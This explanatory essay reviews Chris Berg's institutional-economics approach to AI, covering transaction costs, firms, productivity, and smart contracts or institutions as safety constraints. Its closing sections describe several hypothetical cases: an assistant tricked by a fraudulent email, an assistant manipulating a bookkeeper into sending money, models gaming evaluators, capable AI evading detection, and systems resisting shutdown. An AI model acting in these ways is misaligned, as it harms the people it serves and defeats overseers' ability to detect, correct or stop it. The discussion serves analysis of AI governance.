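# Chris Berg's classical-liberal and institutional economics of AI regulation

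## Chris Berg and the economics he draws on

Chris Berg is a professor of economics at RMIT University in Melbourne who writes on regulation, technology and civil liberties. As a classical liberal, he wants the state to protect rights and property under general laws and otherwise leave people free to deal with one another as they choose. In recent years he has turned to artificial intelligence (AI), often together with Darcy Allen, Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts. They work in institutional economics, which studies the rules, norms and organisations that structure how people deal with one another. Economists call all of these institutions, and examples include contracts, firms and laws. For any new technology, the group asks how it changes the cost of dealing with other people, and which institutions become more or less important as a result.

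Berg came to academic economics from a think tank, the Institute of Public Affairs, which argues for free markets in Australian politics. He was a senior fellow there from 2004 to 2017, according to The Conversation. In 2017 he co-founded the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub, which he co-directed until 2024, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Chris Berg* records. He has also appeared more than twenty times before government and parliamentary inquiries, and from 2019 to 2022 he sat on the committee behind Australia's National Blockchain Roadmap, according to Trinity College's *Professor Chris Berg*.

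RMIT University credits Chris Berg with thirteen books. They include *The Libertarian Alternative* (2016), a political programme for Australia, and *The Classical Liberal Case for Privacy in a World of Surveillance* (2018). He wrote *Understanding the Blockchain Economy* (2019) with Davidson and Potts, and *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020) with Allen and Davidson. Palgrave Macmillan published his *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* in mid-2026. According to the publisher's description, Berg proposes polycentric governance for AI safety, meaning rule-making by many overlapping and partly independent bodies. The description contrasts this with "precautionary control", the policy of restricting a technology until someone shows it is safe.

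### Why firms exist

The economics Berg draws on starts with Coase (1937), who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why anybody needs managers if prices coordinate production so well. Textbooks of the 1930s taught that prices coordinate production by moving workers and machines to the uses where they are worth more. Coase pointed out that this is false inside a company, where a workman changes departments because a manager orders him to.

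Coase's answer was that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A longer contract avoids some of this work but makes it harder for the buyer to specify in advance what the seller should do. A firm replaces these separate contracts with one open-ended agreement, in which a worker accepts a wage and agrees to obey directions within certain limits. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, and checking and enforcing the deal.

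Coase thought that one enormous firm does not take over all production because managers make more mistakes, and each additional task costs more to organise, as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or in another firm. A change in either cost can change the size of firms. A sales tax, for example, makes firms larger because it applies to trade between firms but not to the same work done within one. The effect of inventions is harder to predict. The telephone makes it cheaper to run a distant branch, but also cheaper to deal with a distant supplier, and Coase saw that firms would grow or shrink depending on which cost fell further. AI's effect on firm size is uncertain for the same reason.

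His idea could be made to explain any outcome, since every deal has some cost that an economist could point to. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, wanted a version that made predictions. His prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), begins with two assumptions about people. One is bounded rationality, a term from Herbert Simon, an economist who was also a founder of AI research. As Davidson explains in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Simon's point was that people have limited information, time and mental capacity, so they use rules of thumb and settle for a satisfactory answer. Every complex contract therefore has gaps, because nobody can foresee everything.

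The other assumption is opportunism, Williamson's word for pursuing self-interest by deceit or by exploiting gaps in an agreement. He thought that most people do what they say they will most of the time, and that opportunism becomes a problem when an unforeseen event raises the stakes.

Gaps in a contract cause more trouble when the partners can't easily walk away. Suppose a supplier builds a plant beside one customer's factory. The customer could choose among many bidders before the plant was built, but now the two depend on each other, and either can use a gap in the contract to press the other for better terms. Williamson called such an investment asset-specific because it loses value in any other use. He predicted that people will trade standard goods on the market, and that they will bring a transaction under one owner when it needs specialised investment and is open to large shocks.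 Long-term contracts with safeguards, which he called hybrids, lie in between.

Each arrangement involves trade-offs. Markets give strong incentives and leave disputes to the courts. Firms can order people to adapt, but they weaken incentives and settle disputes internally. A large firm can't avoid these trade-offs by promising to interfere in its divisions only when that would help. The owner keeps the accounts and can shift profits, so a division has little reason to believe the promise.

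Researchers had published more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006, and Williamson cites a review that found the results broadly favourable. He also called public policy an under-used application of the theory, and Berg and his colleagues extend it from supply contracts to one such policy question, the regulation of a new technology.

### Comparing real alternatives

Williamson drew a rule for policy from this work, and much of Berg's approach to regulation rests on the same idea. Williamson complained that economists used to fault markets for their transaction costs and then prescribe a government remedy as if government had no costs. In comparative institutional analysis, economists must instead compare real alternatives with one another, never with an ideal, and recognise that each has its own costs, ignorance and self-interest.

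The strict form of the rule is Williamson's "remediableness" criterion. If nobody can describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after the cost of introducing it, we should presume that the existing arrangement is efficient. A critic can rebut this presumption by showing that the obstacles to reform are unfair, for instance because they come from a dominant firm's predatory conduct.

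A case from Williamson's career shows the rule's appeal. In 1966–67 he advised the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, which was preparing a case against Schwinn, a bicycle maker that restricted what its franchised dealers could do. The lawyers considered the restrictions anticompetitive, but Williamson thought they might protect the quality of the franchise. The government won in the Supreme Court, which effectively reversed itself about a decade later.

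The criterion favours whatever already exists. This bias is reasonable for an industry that has had decades to sort out its contracts, but less so for AI, where the existing arrangements are new and few people have had time to try others. The criterion also applies to both sides, so someone who objects that regulators are ignorant and open to lobbying has to grant that companies, insurers and voluntary standards bodies have the same faults, and then compare them with regulators.

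### What planners cannot know, and what communities can do

Friedrich Hayek explained why central authorities are likely to lack the knowledge they need. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) was part of the calculation debate, which was about whether a central planner could allocate resources without market prices. Hayek argued that the problem would be purely one of logic if one mind had all the facts, but that the facts are scattered among many people. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will soon be gone. A ministry cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping unlike things together.

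Prices carry enough of this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without being ordered to and without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. This is an emergent order, a pattern that arises from many separate choices and that nobody designed. Hayek did not claim that the result is perfect, and he granted that prices work less well when they are rigid.

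Hayek also conceded that, for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position. So how strong his argument is against an AI regulator depends on what the regulator needs to know. Whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen seems to be a question for experts, while judging whether a particular hospital can use the model safely on a night shift seems to require something much more like the shipper's knowledge.

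Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 prize with Williamson, studied arrangements that are neither markets nor ministries. Her best-known subject was shared resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where each person's use leaves less for the rest and outsiders are hard to keep away. Standard theory predicted that users would ruin them unless a government stepped in. Ostrom and her colleagues collected cases of success and failure from around the world and looked for the rules that made the difference. She could not find any, because the particular rules varied too much from place to place. What the lasting systems had in common was more general, and she called these regularities design principles:

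- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
- Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Sanctions are graduated: they start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Disputes get a quick, cheap, local hearing.
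- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies that had assessed the principles and found that about two-thirds supported them. Experiments have produced similar evidence. In Ostrom's laboratory games, eight people drew on a common pool, and when they could not talk they overused it even more than game theory predicts. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return after paying the fines. In a similar exercise in rural Colombia, villagers who could talk to one another took less from a forest than villagers under a weakly enforced outside rule, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

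The idea of polycentric governance comes from earlier work on American cities by Elinor Ostrom's husband, Vincent, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to merge small police forces into large ones. Elinor Ostrom's teams compared forces serving similar neighbourhoods and never found a large centralised department that did better across their measures. But a few large providers supplied crime laboratories and radio communication to a metropolitan area more efficiently. Her findings therefore don't support decentralising everything. They suggest that the right size for an organisation depends on its task, so testing an AI system may require a different size of organisation than deciding how a school uses it.

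### What the liberalism adds

Berg's preference for freedom must have another source, because a reader could accept everything so far and still favour strict licensing of AI. Williamson said explicitly that he wanted to move past the old debate over markets versus hierarchies and give both their place.

Berg draws on classical liberalism, and in his book on privacy he names its principles as the rule of law, individual rights, property and "entrepreneurial evolution". The rule of law requires general rules, known in advance, that bind officials as well as citizens. Individual rights limit what a government may do to a person, even for a good end. Both rest on the view that people need not justify their actions in advance, and that anyone who wants to coerce them must justify doing so. The precautionary principle reverses this burden of proof by requiring developers to show first that their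 technology is safe. The dispute over AI rules is therefore partly moral, and measuring transaction costs will not settle it.

Liberals also disagree among themselves about technology. *Classical Liberalism and the Problem of Technological Change*, a book chapter, starts from the premise that free exchange needs a few stable legal rules, above all property rights that courts will enforce. A new technology can widen people's freedom and at the same time weaken those rules. Some libertarians welcome the technology anyway, and others put the legal order first. Liberals also accept limits on liberty where it conflicts with other people's autonomy, so they have no principled objection to rules against proven harm. They disagree about how much proof is needed for a possible harm, and that question is difficult to answer for AI.

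### From blockchains to AI

Berg and his co-authors had already applied these tools to blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so no single bank or registry has to maintain it. Launching *The New Technologies of Freedom*, Berg (2020) described the RMIT hub as the first centre in the world for social science research on blockchain. Berg, Davidson and Potts saw blockchain as a new institution, a way of recording who owns and owes what that could compete with firms and governments, whereas engineers tended to see a clever database. They called the study of this institution "institutional cryptoeconomics".

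Berg's paper titles use older economic vocabulary. Among his papers from 2017 and 2018, Exaly, a publication database, lists one on "outsourcing vertical integration" to distributed ledgers and another offering a "transaction cost diagnosis" of populism. Coase's question about the boundary of the firm applies readily to these ledgers, because a cheaper way to keep trustworthy records should change which transactions people bring inside a company.

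Williamson's theory also shows a limit of the approach. A smart contract is an agreement written as code that a blockchain carries out automatically. This removes one opening for opportunism, because neither party can refuse to do what the code prescribes. But it doesn't overcome bounded rationality, because the programmers cannot foresee everything either. When something unforeseen happens, a self-executing agreement is harder to adapt than one that two people can renegotiate.

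AI entered this programme as a technology related to blockchain. *Institutional Acceleration* (2025), which Berg wrote with co-authors, treats the two, along with quantum computing, cryptography and satellite networks, as technologies that change how people coordinate. According to the publisher's description, Berg's 2026 book engages with "theorists such as Hayek, Kirzner, Simon, and Schumpeter". Israel Kirzner attributed profit to entrepreneurs' alertness to opportunities that others have missed, and Joseph Schumpeter described how new products and methods destroy old industries. The description does not name Ostrom, though the term "polycentric governance" comes from her circle and Berg and his co-authors cite her in the 2025 book.

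Coase and Williamson are also missing from it, though they are the source of the transaction-cost reasoning that Berg shares with his colleagues. The explicit application of Williamson to AI is Davidson's own work, as is the conclusion in Davidson's paper that AI does not make central planning viable for a nation or a firm.

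## How AI changes transaction costs and economic organisation

The group's economic claim about AI starts inside the firm. Potts, Allen, Berg and Ilyushina made it in a 2023 working paper titled *Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs*. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agency costs are the costs of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests, plus the loss that remains when they do not. For an employer, these include supervisors' wages, bonuses, and work that staff do badly when unsupervised.

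Managers can't do everything themselves, so they delegate to people who have their own interests. Davidson, citing the 2023 paper, notes that machines are not opportunistic, so delegating to them should not create an agency problem. A firm that moves work from employees to a language model can therefore spend less on supervision and incentives. In an application of Coase's reasoning, Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) add in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* that AI may lower various transaction costs and bring about "the reorganisation of economic activity".

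Davidson calls the point about opportunism trivial, because delegating to a machine has other costs. Someone has to spell out what an experienced employee knows without being told. The machine may keep following its instructions after circumstances have changed, and the software may have faults. A firm gains only if these costs are lower than the agency costs it saves, a comparison Davidson left to later research.

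An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision. Davidson compares machines that seem to decide to a vending machine, which makes no choice because a person decided in advance what it would do. On that view, an AI agent is a capital good, a manufactured tool for producing other things, and its failures are defects like those of a lathe.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think the comparison with an employee is closer in one respect. Developers can't specify everything they want when they train a system, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every case, so nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. Its user has to check the work and bear the loss from any errors the checks miss. Those are agency costs by the definition above, even though the system isn't shirking. The claim in the 2023 paper's title may still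 prove right, but only if AI agents need less checking than the people they replace.

AI may also make the remaining employees harder to motivate. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an employer who can't write effort into a contract. In the model, AI makes all work easier, but it makes merely satisfactory work easier by more than high-effort work, so the employer has to pay a larger premium to get high effort. Some employers then replace demanding, well-paid jobs with undemanding, badly paid ones, even where the demanding jobs would create more total value. This result is theoretical, as is the claim it qualifies.

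### From the firm to the whole economy

Allen, Berg and Potts (2025), in *Institutional Acceleration*, extend the argument from firms to the economy. They argue that earlier technological revolutions changed how people organise things, whereas AI, blockchain and other digital technologies change how people coordinate economic activity. Their "supertransition" thesis is that these technologies matter because, in combination, they make new institutions possible. They expect the result to be a more open, complex and global economy.

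For example, an AI agent could find a small exporter a buyer abroad and negotiate terms, a smart contract could hold the payment until delivery, and a satellite link could connect a village that has no cable. Each technology removes a different obstacle to the same sale, so the sale may need all of them.

Davidson expected AI itself to make existing arrangements more efficient, but thought it "less likely to induce the emergence of entirely new institutional structures". The two positions are compatible if the new institutions come from AI and blockchain together, or mostly from blockchain, but then AI contributes less to them.

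AI could plausibly make at least one new kind of market practical without a blockchain. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues discuss a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It pairs people on two sides of a market, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The method needs everyone to rank a great many options, which is more than most people will do. This has kept it out of most markets, and job and dating platforms use cruder recommendations instead. An AI agent could work out the ranking from a person's description, in ordinary language, of what they want.

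### Will firms shrink or grow?

ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, states that AI "is collapsing" transaction costs. A fall in transaction costs doesn't necessarily mean that firms will buy more and make less, as an illustration with invented numbers shows.

| Situation | Cost of doing the work in-house | Cost of buying it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
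| Before AI | 100 | 80 + 30 in transaction costs = 110 | In-house |
| AI cuts transaction costs to 10 | 100 | 80 + 10 = 90 | Buy |
| AI also cuts in-house costs by 15 | 85 | 80 + 10 = 90 | In-house |
| The supplier uses AI too and charges 15 less | 85 | 65 + 10 = 75 | Buy |

We can't tell from a fall in transaction costs alone whether work will move into or out of firms, because that also depends on what happens to other costs. In the third row, any in-house saving of more than 10 brings the work back into the firm. The fourth row matters because a supplier can usually buy the same AI as its customer. The direction of change is therefore an empirical question and may differ between industries.

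Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, because AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* suggests that language models could also improve contracts by drafting clauses and listing contingencies at almost no extra cost. Contracts with fewer gaps would leave less room for the opportunism that Williamson thought led firms to bring specialised transactions in-house. Davidson considers a similar "brute force solution", in which AI simulates many possible futures and plans for each, but doubts that AI could predict well enough outside its training data.

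Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect AI to make firms bigger. People can pass on only a small part of what they know, which limits how much a head office can manage, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. A firm's agents also generate data as they work, which the firm can use to improve all of them at once. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across industries, contrary to the expectation that AI will make the economy more open.

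Williamson's framework also leaves the question open. Davidson uses it to predict less hierarchy and more planning, but admits that "less hierarchy" could mean fewer firms or smaller ones. The savings from AI are also easy to overstate. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) points out that a system that is simple to use still needs specialists elsewhere in the organisation, for instance in data governance. A manager who counts only the hours saved by the system's users will miss the cost of those specialists.

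### Can AI make central planning work?

Davidson rejects the idea that AI might change the answer to the calculation debate by relieving planners' bounded rationality. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, proposed a computing solution in 1967. Davidson begins the argument against it by distinguishing three meanings of bounded rationality.

Some economists treat bounded rationality as a constraint on a calculation, like a limited budget, and AI is very likely to remove that constraint. Behavioural economists use the term to mean systematic bias, which AI could correct in theory but has sometimes copied. For example, a recruitment tool at Amazon learned to favour men from ten years of mostly male résumés. Simon was interested in how people decide under real uncertainty, when they can't list the possible outcomes and assign them probabilities. Davidson thinks AI only partly overcomes this limit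 because so much of the relevant knowledge is specific to a particular situation.

Lynne Kiesling, an economist whom Davidson quotes, asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You probably couldn't say until you were at an airport with a free fountain, or at a café after walking five miles in the heat. A planner can't collect these preferences in advance, however fast the computer, because people form them when they have to choose.

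Davidson also argues that AI is backward-looking because it learns from existing data, while an entrepreneur notices what nobody has noticed before. Later evidence has weakened this argument, which relied on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots on questions from May to August.

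Kiesling's point is more durable, though AI may get closer to this kind of knowledge than Davidson expected. Shahidi and colleagues describe a house-hunting assistant that notices a buyer's taste for large windows and nearby parks before the buyer mentions either. But the buyer's own agent would have this knowledge, and it might keep it from sellers to get a better price. People would have similar reasons to withhold information from a planner. Good personal agents might therefore help markets more than they help government planners.

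Large companies seem to be an exception, since some of them are bigger than small countries and they plan all the time. Davidson borrows an explanation from the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. A carmaker can tell whether its steel division is worth keeping by looking at what steel costs elsewhere. If one firm owned every steelworks and every factory that used steel, there would be no outside price, and its managers could not tell a profit from a loss. Rothbard concluded that a firm can't grow so large that it absorbs the markets whose prices it needs for these calculations.

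Davidson's historical example is less convincing. In the early 1920s, General Motors tried to codify local information and send it to headquarters, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Alfred Sloan, its president, hurriedly set up reports from dealers and hired a firm to supply data on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that internal planning needs outside market knowledge. But sales figures are recorded facts of the sort computers handle well, so the episode could equally suggest that AI extends what a head office can plan.

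Markets with AI agents may have a calculation problem of their own. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent will sometimes buy things its user would not have chosen. These mistakes barely distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. But if many people use copies of one model, the copies may all err in the same direction, or somebody may manipulate them into favouring certain sellers. Prices would then stop reflecting what people want. In Hayek's example, thousands of tin users respond separately to a higher price, and AI could make such responses less independent.

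### The costs AI adds

Agents that help one person by lowering transaction costs can cause problems when everyone has one. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. AI lets an applicant write a tailored letter in seconds, so employers receive far more letters, spend more on screening them and find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of writing a letter used to be a sign that the applicant was serious. Some transaction costs provide this kind of information, so removing them can make a market work worse.

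Sellers will also respond to AI shoppers, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some to find more elaborate ways of hiding the true price. Prices for the same product largely failed to converge on the internet, though many economists had predicted they would because shoppers could compare them so easily. Websites may need to verify that a visitor is a person, or that an agent acts for the person it names. Some already charge for access. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, lets site owners bill AI systems for each visit.

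It also matters who supplies the agent. A shopper with an independent agent can take it from one store to another. A shopper who uses the store's agent gets better integration, but the store may steer the purchase and make it harder to leave. Transaction costs can therefore be low within one platform while the cost of switching to another is high. Shahidi and colleagues conclude in their chapter that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question. Berg and his co-authors can cite that chapter to support the view that AI changes transaction costs, but not the view that the total must fall.

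Hadfield and Koh add that pricing algorithms have learned, in laboratory studies and in real markets, to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. They also warn that copies of one system can fail together. Automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in share values in fifteen minutes.

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, both law professors, make a more sweeping objection in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another, and that it is likely to destroy civic institutions such as universities, the free press and the rule of law. They use "institutions" to mean organisations with a public purpose, in which people learn from colleagues, challenge one another and answer for their decisions. Berg and his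 co-authors use the word more broadly, to include new kinds of contract as well as organisations such as universities.

The two sides are therefore partly addressing different questions, but they do disagree about friction. A transaction-cost economist would count a meeting in which an editor questions a reporter as a coordination cost, while Hartzog and Silbey would say that such exchanges are how a newspaper gets things right. The flood of job applications shows that the worry about losing friction can be well founded in a particular case. It doesn't establish that AI will destroy institutions in general, since employers, newspapers and universities can change their procedures. For comparative institutional analysis, the question would be how quickly they can do so and what they lose in the meantime.

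### Work and productivity

Allen and Berg's 2023 submission relied on *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) for evidence that AI raises productivity. In the paper's experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it. On eighteen realistic tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher in quality.

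The gains that Allen and colleagues described as "across-the-board" came from only half of the experiment. In the other half, the researchers set a business problem designed to lie beyond GPT-4's abilities, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Today's models are far stronger, so these figures are out of date. The need to check AI's answers still bears on agency costs, because a consultant who trusts a wrong answer imposes a loss on the client.

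Queensland Economy Watch's *AI, Productivity, and “Infinite Intelligence”* (2025) reports that by August 2025 Berg was citing studies with a wider range of productivity gains, 17–45% for white-collar workers. It also reports his argument that AI could be the greatest boost to productivity since the Industrial Revolution. The blog's author, who took part in the discussion, shared some of Berg's optimism but challenged his description of AI as "effectively infinite intelligence".

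Surveys of whole firms have found much smaller effects. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, and the average effect on employment was zero.

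Both findings can be right, because an experiment measures selected tasks that people do with AI, while a firm's output also depends on the tasks they do without it and on whether anyone uses the time saved. The survey also covers years when many firms had barely begun to use AI, so it is a poor guide to what the agents of late 2026 can do. Even so, Berg's 17–45% is not a valid estimate for a firm or a country.

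The group argued in 2023 that many productivity gains would come from "replacing tasks not jobs". Allen and colleagues reasoned that generative AI works through co-production, in which a person has to find a worthwhile problem, write the prompt, judge the output and try again. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* quotes this argument, along with unions' warnings of heavy job losses and concerns that AI would take over the simple work through which people enter a trade.

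That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but agents now need much less prompting. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work of its model Claude instead of writing code line by line. People still choose the goals, so some co-production remains. But one person can now supervise work that used to take several people, and it isn't obvious that a human should review every decision. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement.

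People can still lose their jobs when AI replaces only some of their tasks. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of each of ten employees, and demand for their work stays the same, eight people can do what is left. Two jobs are then lost, even though that type of job still exists. Whether this happens depends on how much more people buy when the work becomes cheaper, which can't be determined from the distinction between tasks and jobs.

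The most suggestive recent figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

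This pattern fits Berg's view, as reported by Queensland Economy Watch, that educated professionals may face more disruption than low-skilled workers. Australia's Finance Sector Union had told the parliamentary inquiry to expect the reverse. The pattern fits less well with the claim that jobs are safe. Executives asked about AI's effect on employment may not have counted posts they never advertised. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could also have held back recruitment. To separate these explanations, economists would need to compare hiring in similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

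## Whether institutions can make AI safe

A business saves money by handing work to an AI system only if it doesn't have to check every step. Berg, Davidson and Potts proposed a way to avoid such checking in a 2023 paper, *Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots*. Language models improvise, invent facts and sometimes depart from what their users intend, so the three economists thought it a big risk to give one free access even to email. Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’* quotes them as saying the models are "too unpredictable" to control systems that need security.

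Their remedy restricts what the model can do without changing the model itself. Users agree on what the model may do and write these rules into a smart contract. The model can propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only if it complies with the rules. Each group of users can have its own blockchain with its own rules, so nobody has to decide the future of civilisation first.

They preferred this to a regulator, Future Campus reports, "because there is no hierarchical power without discretion". An official who can approve a system can also make mistakes, play favourites or change the policy. A rule on a blockchain is much harder for one person to alter, because nobody controls the ledger alone.

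### What a spending rule can stop

Suppose a small business lets an assistant pay its bills through a smart contract with two rules. The assistant may pay only the electricity company, the phone company and a stationery supplier, and no payment may exceed $500. A fraudulent email might trick the assistant into trying to send $300 to a stranger, but the contract would block the payment because the stranger isn't on the list. It would also block a payment of $4,500 if the assistant misread the supplier's bill for $450. The owner gets this protection without knowing how the model works.

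The two rules don't limit the total, though. Twenty payments of $500 to the supplier would all go through and cost the business $10,000. A third rule, such as a ceiling of $1,500 a month, would cap that loss. Even then, the contract can't verify that the stationery arrived. Somebody has to report the delivery, and the code will act on that report even if it is false.

The contract also has no effect on what the assistant writes. The assistant could tell the owner that the supplier has changed banks and ask them to add the new account to the list, or persuade the bookkeeper to send $20,000 from another account. In both cases a person with full authority would do the damage, and the assistant would have broken no rule. Smart contracts suit actions that pass through a narrow channel, such as payments, but much of a language model's influence comes through people who take its advice or use its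 code.

Somebody still has to edit the list when the business changes supplier, and that person has some of the discretion that Berg and his co-authors distrust in a regulator. If nobody can edit the list, the business can't pay its new supplier. A bank could set similar limits on an ordinary account, and it may also be able to reverse a fraudulent transfer. Williamson recommended comparing real alternatives, and on that basis the case for the blockchain has to rest on what it adds, mainly protection against the bank itself. Strangers trading across borders may value that protection highly, but a business that trusts its bank gains little from it.

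### Order that nobody designed

Berg's 2026 book also discusses alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users, or people in general, intend. In its description of the book, the publisher presents neural networks, the kind of system behind language models, as emergent orders. One chapter title contrasts "design" with "discovery" in the development of AI.

The comparison with a market has a clear basis in how developers make these systems. Developers choose the data and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to improve the score, so no engineer writes the rules that the neural network follows. Networks develop abilities that nobody planned, and developers sometimes discover them only after release. But buyers and sellers in a market pursue their own purposes, whereas a single company chooses a network's target and decides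 when to stop training. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, since the breeder selects for a trait without designing the dog.

The idea that nobody designed the network in detail can support opposite conclusions about safety. If it is true, a regulator can't check the network against a blueprint, which favours Berg's scepticism about control from above. But the developer also can't promise how the network will behave in a new situation, and many safety researchers start from that worry. The description lists interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a network, among the book's topics.

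The later chapters include "Alignment as an Institutional Problem" and "Doomerism and the Institutions of Liberty". "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects advanced AI to kill or overpower humanity. The safety proposals in the description emphasise "pluralism, contestability, and due process". This means more than one body should make the rules, people should be able to challenge them, and anyone affected by a decision should get a fair hearing. These are standards for making decisions, and they don't specify what a safe system would have to be like. A liberal could answer that people disagree about what AI should do, so a fair way of deciding has to come first.

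### Living with agents nobody can inspect

The best case for the institutional view is that people already live with powerful agents whose aims they can't inspect. An employer can't read an employee's mind, and voters can't check a minister's motives. They rely instead on contracts that set limits, courts that punish misconduct, and rivals who can take over the job. None of these requires the agent to have good aims. If they also work on AI, nobody has to wait for interpretability researchers to discover an AI's aims.

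Alignment can also succeed and still leave people in danger, because an AI system that obeys its user perfectly is only as safe as that user. Nuclear weapons reliably do what their owners want, and the remaining danger comes from the owners. Some AI safety researchers add that whoever causes a catastrophe will probably have ignored the best practice of the day, so these researchers would put more effort into oversight and less into better training methods.

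Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies institutional economics to the inside of a single AI system. Developers commonly use human feedback to align language models. People rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Chai compares this to a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where every transaction requires a policeman. People can supervise a smaller share of a system's work when it takes thousands of steps by itself, and the system may learn only to produce answers that look good to the evaluator.

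Chai would divide the system into five modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, and make them compete for computing resources. If the exploration module makes up an answer because that is quick, the knowledge module detects that the answer conflicts with its stored facts, and the modules responsible get fewer resources in later rounds. Honest work should then become the best way for each module to keep its resources. People would still choose the modules, set the links between them and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

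The 2023 paper puts rules around a model, while Chai redesigns the model's internals. Chai also treats human oversight as permanent and keeps feedback training as a complement to the redesign. One weakness, which Chai partly acknowledges, is that the modules might all settle on bland answers that take few resources and cause no conflict. More generally, the designer needs some measure of performance to decide which module gets more resources. If that measure rewards answers that merely look right, the original problem recurs in how resources are allocated. Chai's paper is theoretical and includes no experiment comparing the behaviour of such a system with that of an ordinary one.

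In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib look much further ahead, arguing that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even a distant future with very capable AI and space colonies. Their cautionary example is Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as pressure on wages, but growth and the welfare state prevented the crisis he predicted. Goldstein and Salib think predictions of AI catastrophe often make the same mistake of extending a trend without accounting for how institutions respond.

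Goldstein and Salib give the state a larger role than Berg, Davidson and Potts did in 2023. In their account, courts would make people pay for the harm they cause, governments would break up firms with too much market power, and voters who lost work to AI would demand redistribution. They also differ from Berg over what an AI agent is. His publisher's description calls agents capital goods, whereas Goldstein and Salib think that AI systems with goals of their own should have legal rights and duties. They concede that elections would need new rules, because anyone with enough computing power could otherwise create millions of AI voters.

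### When the agent is stronger than the institution

Many alignment researchers doubt that experience with people and companies carries over to very capable AI. They point out that institutions depend on conditions so common among people that we rarely notice them: somebody can punish an offender, no offender is stronger than everyone else combined, and both sides share some interests.

Economists usually model punishment by comparing the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A fraud worth $50,000 isn't worth attempting if it carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, because the expected fine is $100,000. A very capable AI system might reduce the chance of detection almost to zero, and a system that owns nothing can't lose money. The threat of switching it off works only if it has some reason to avoid that, and safety researchers fear systems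 with a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

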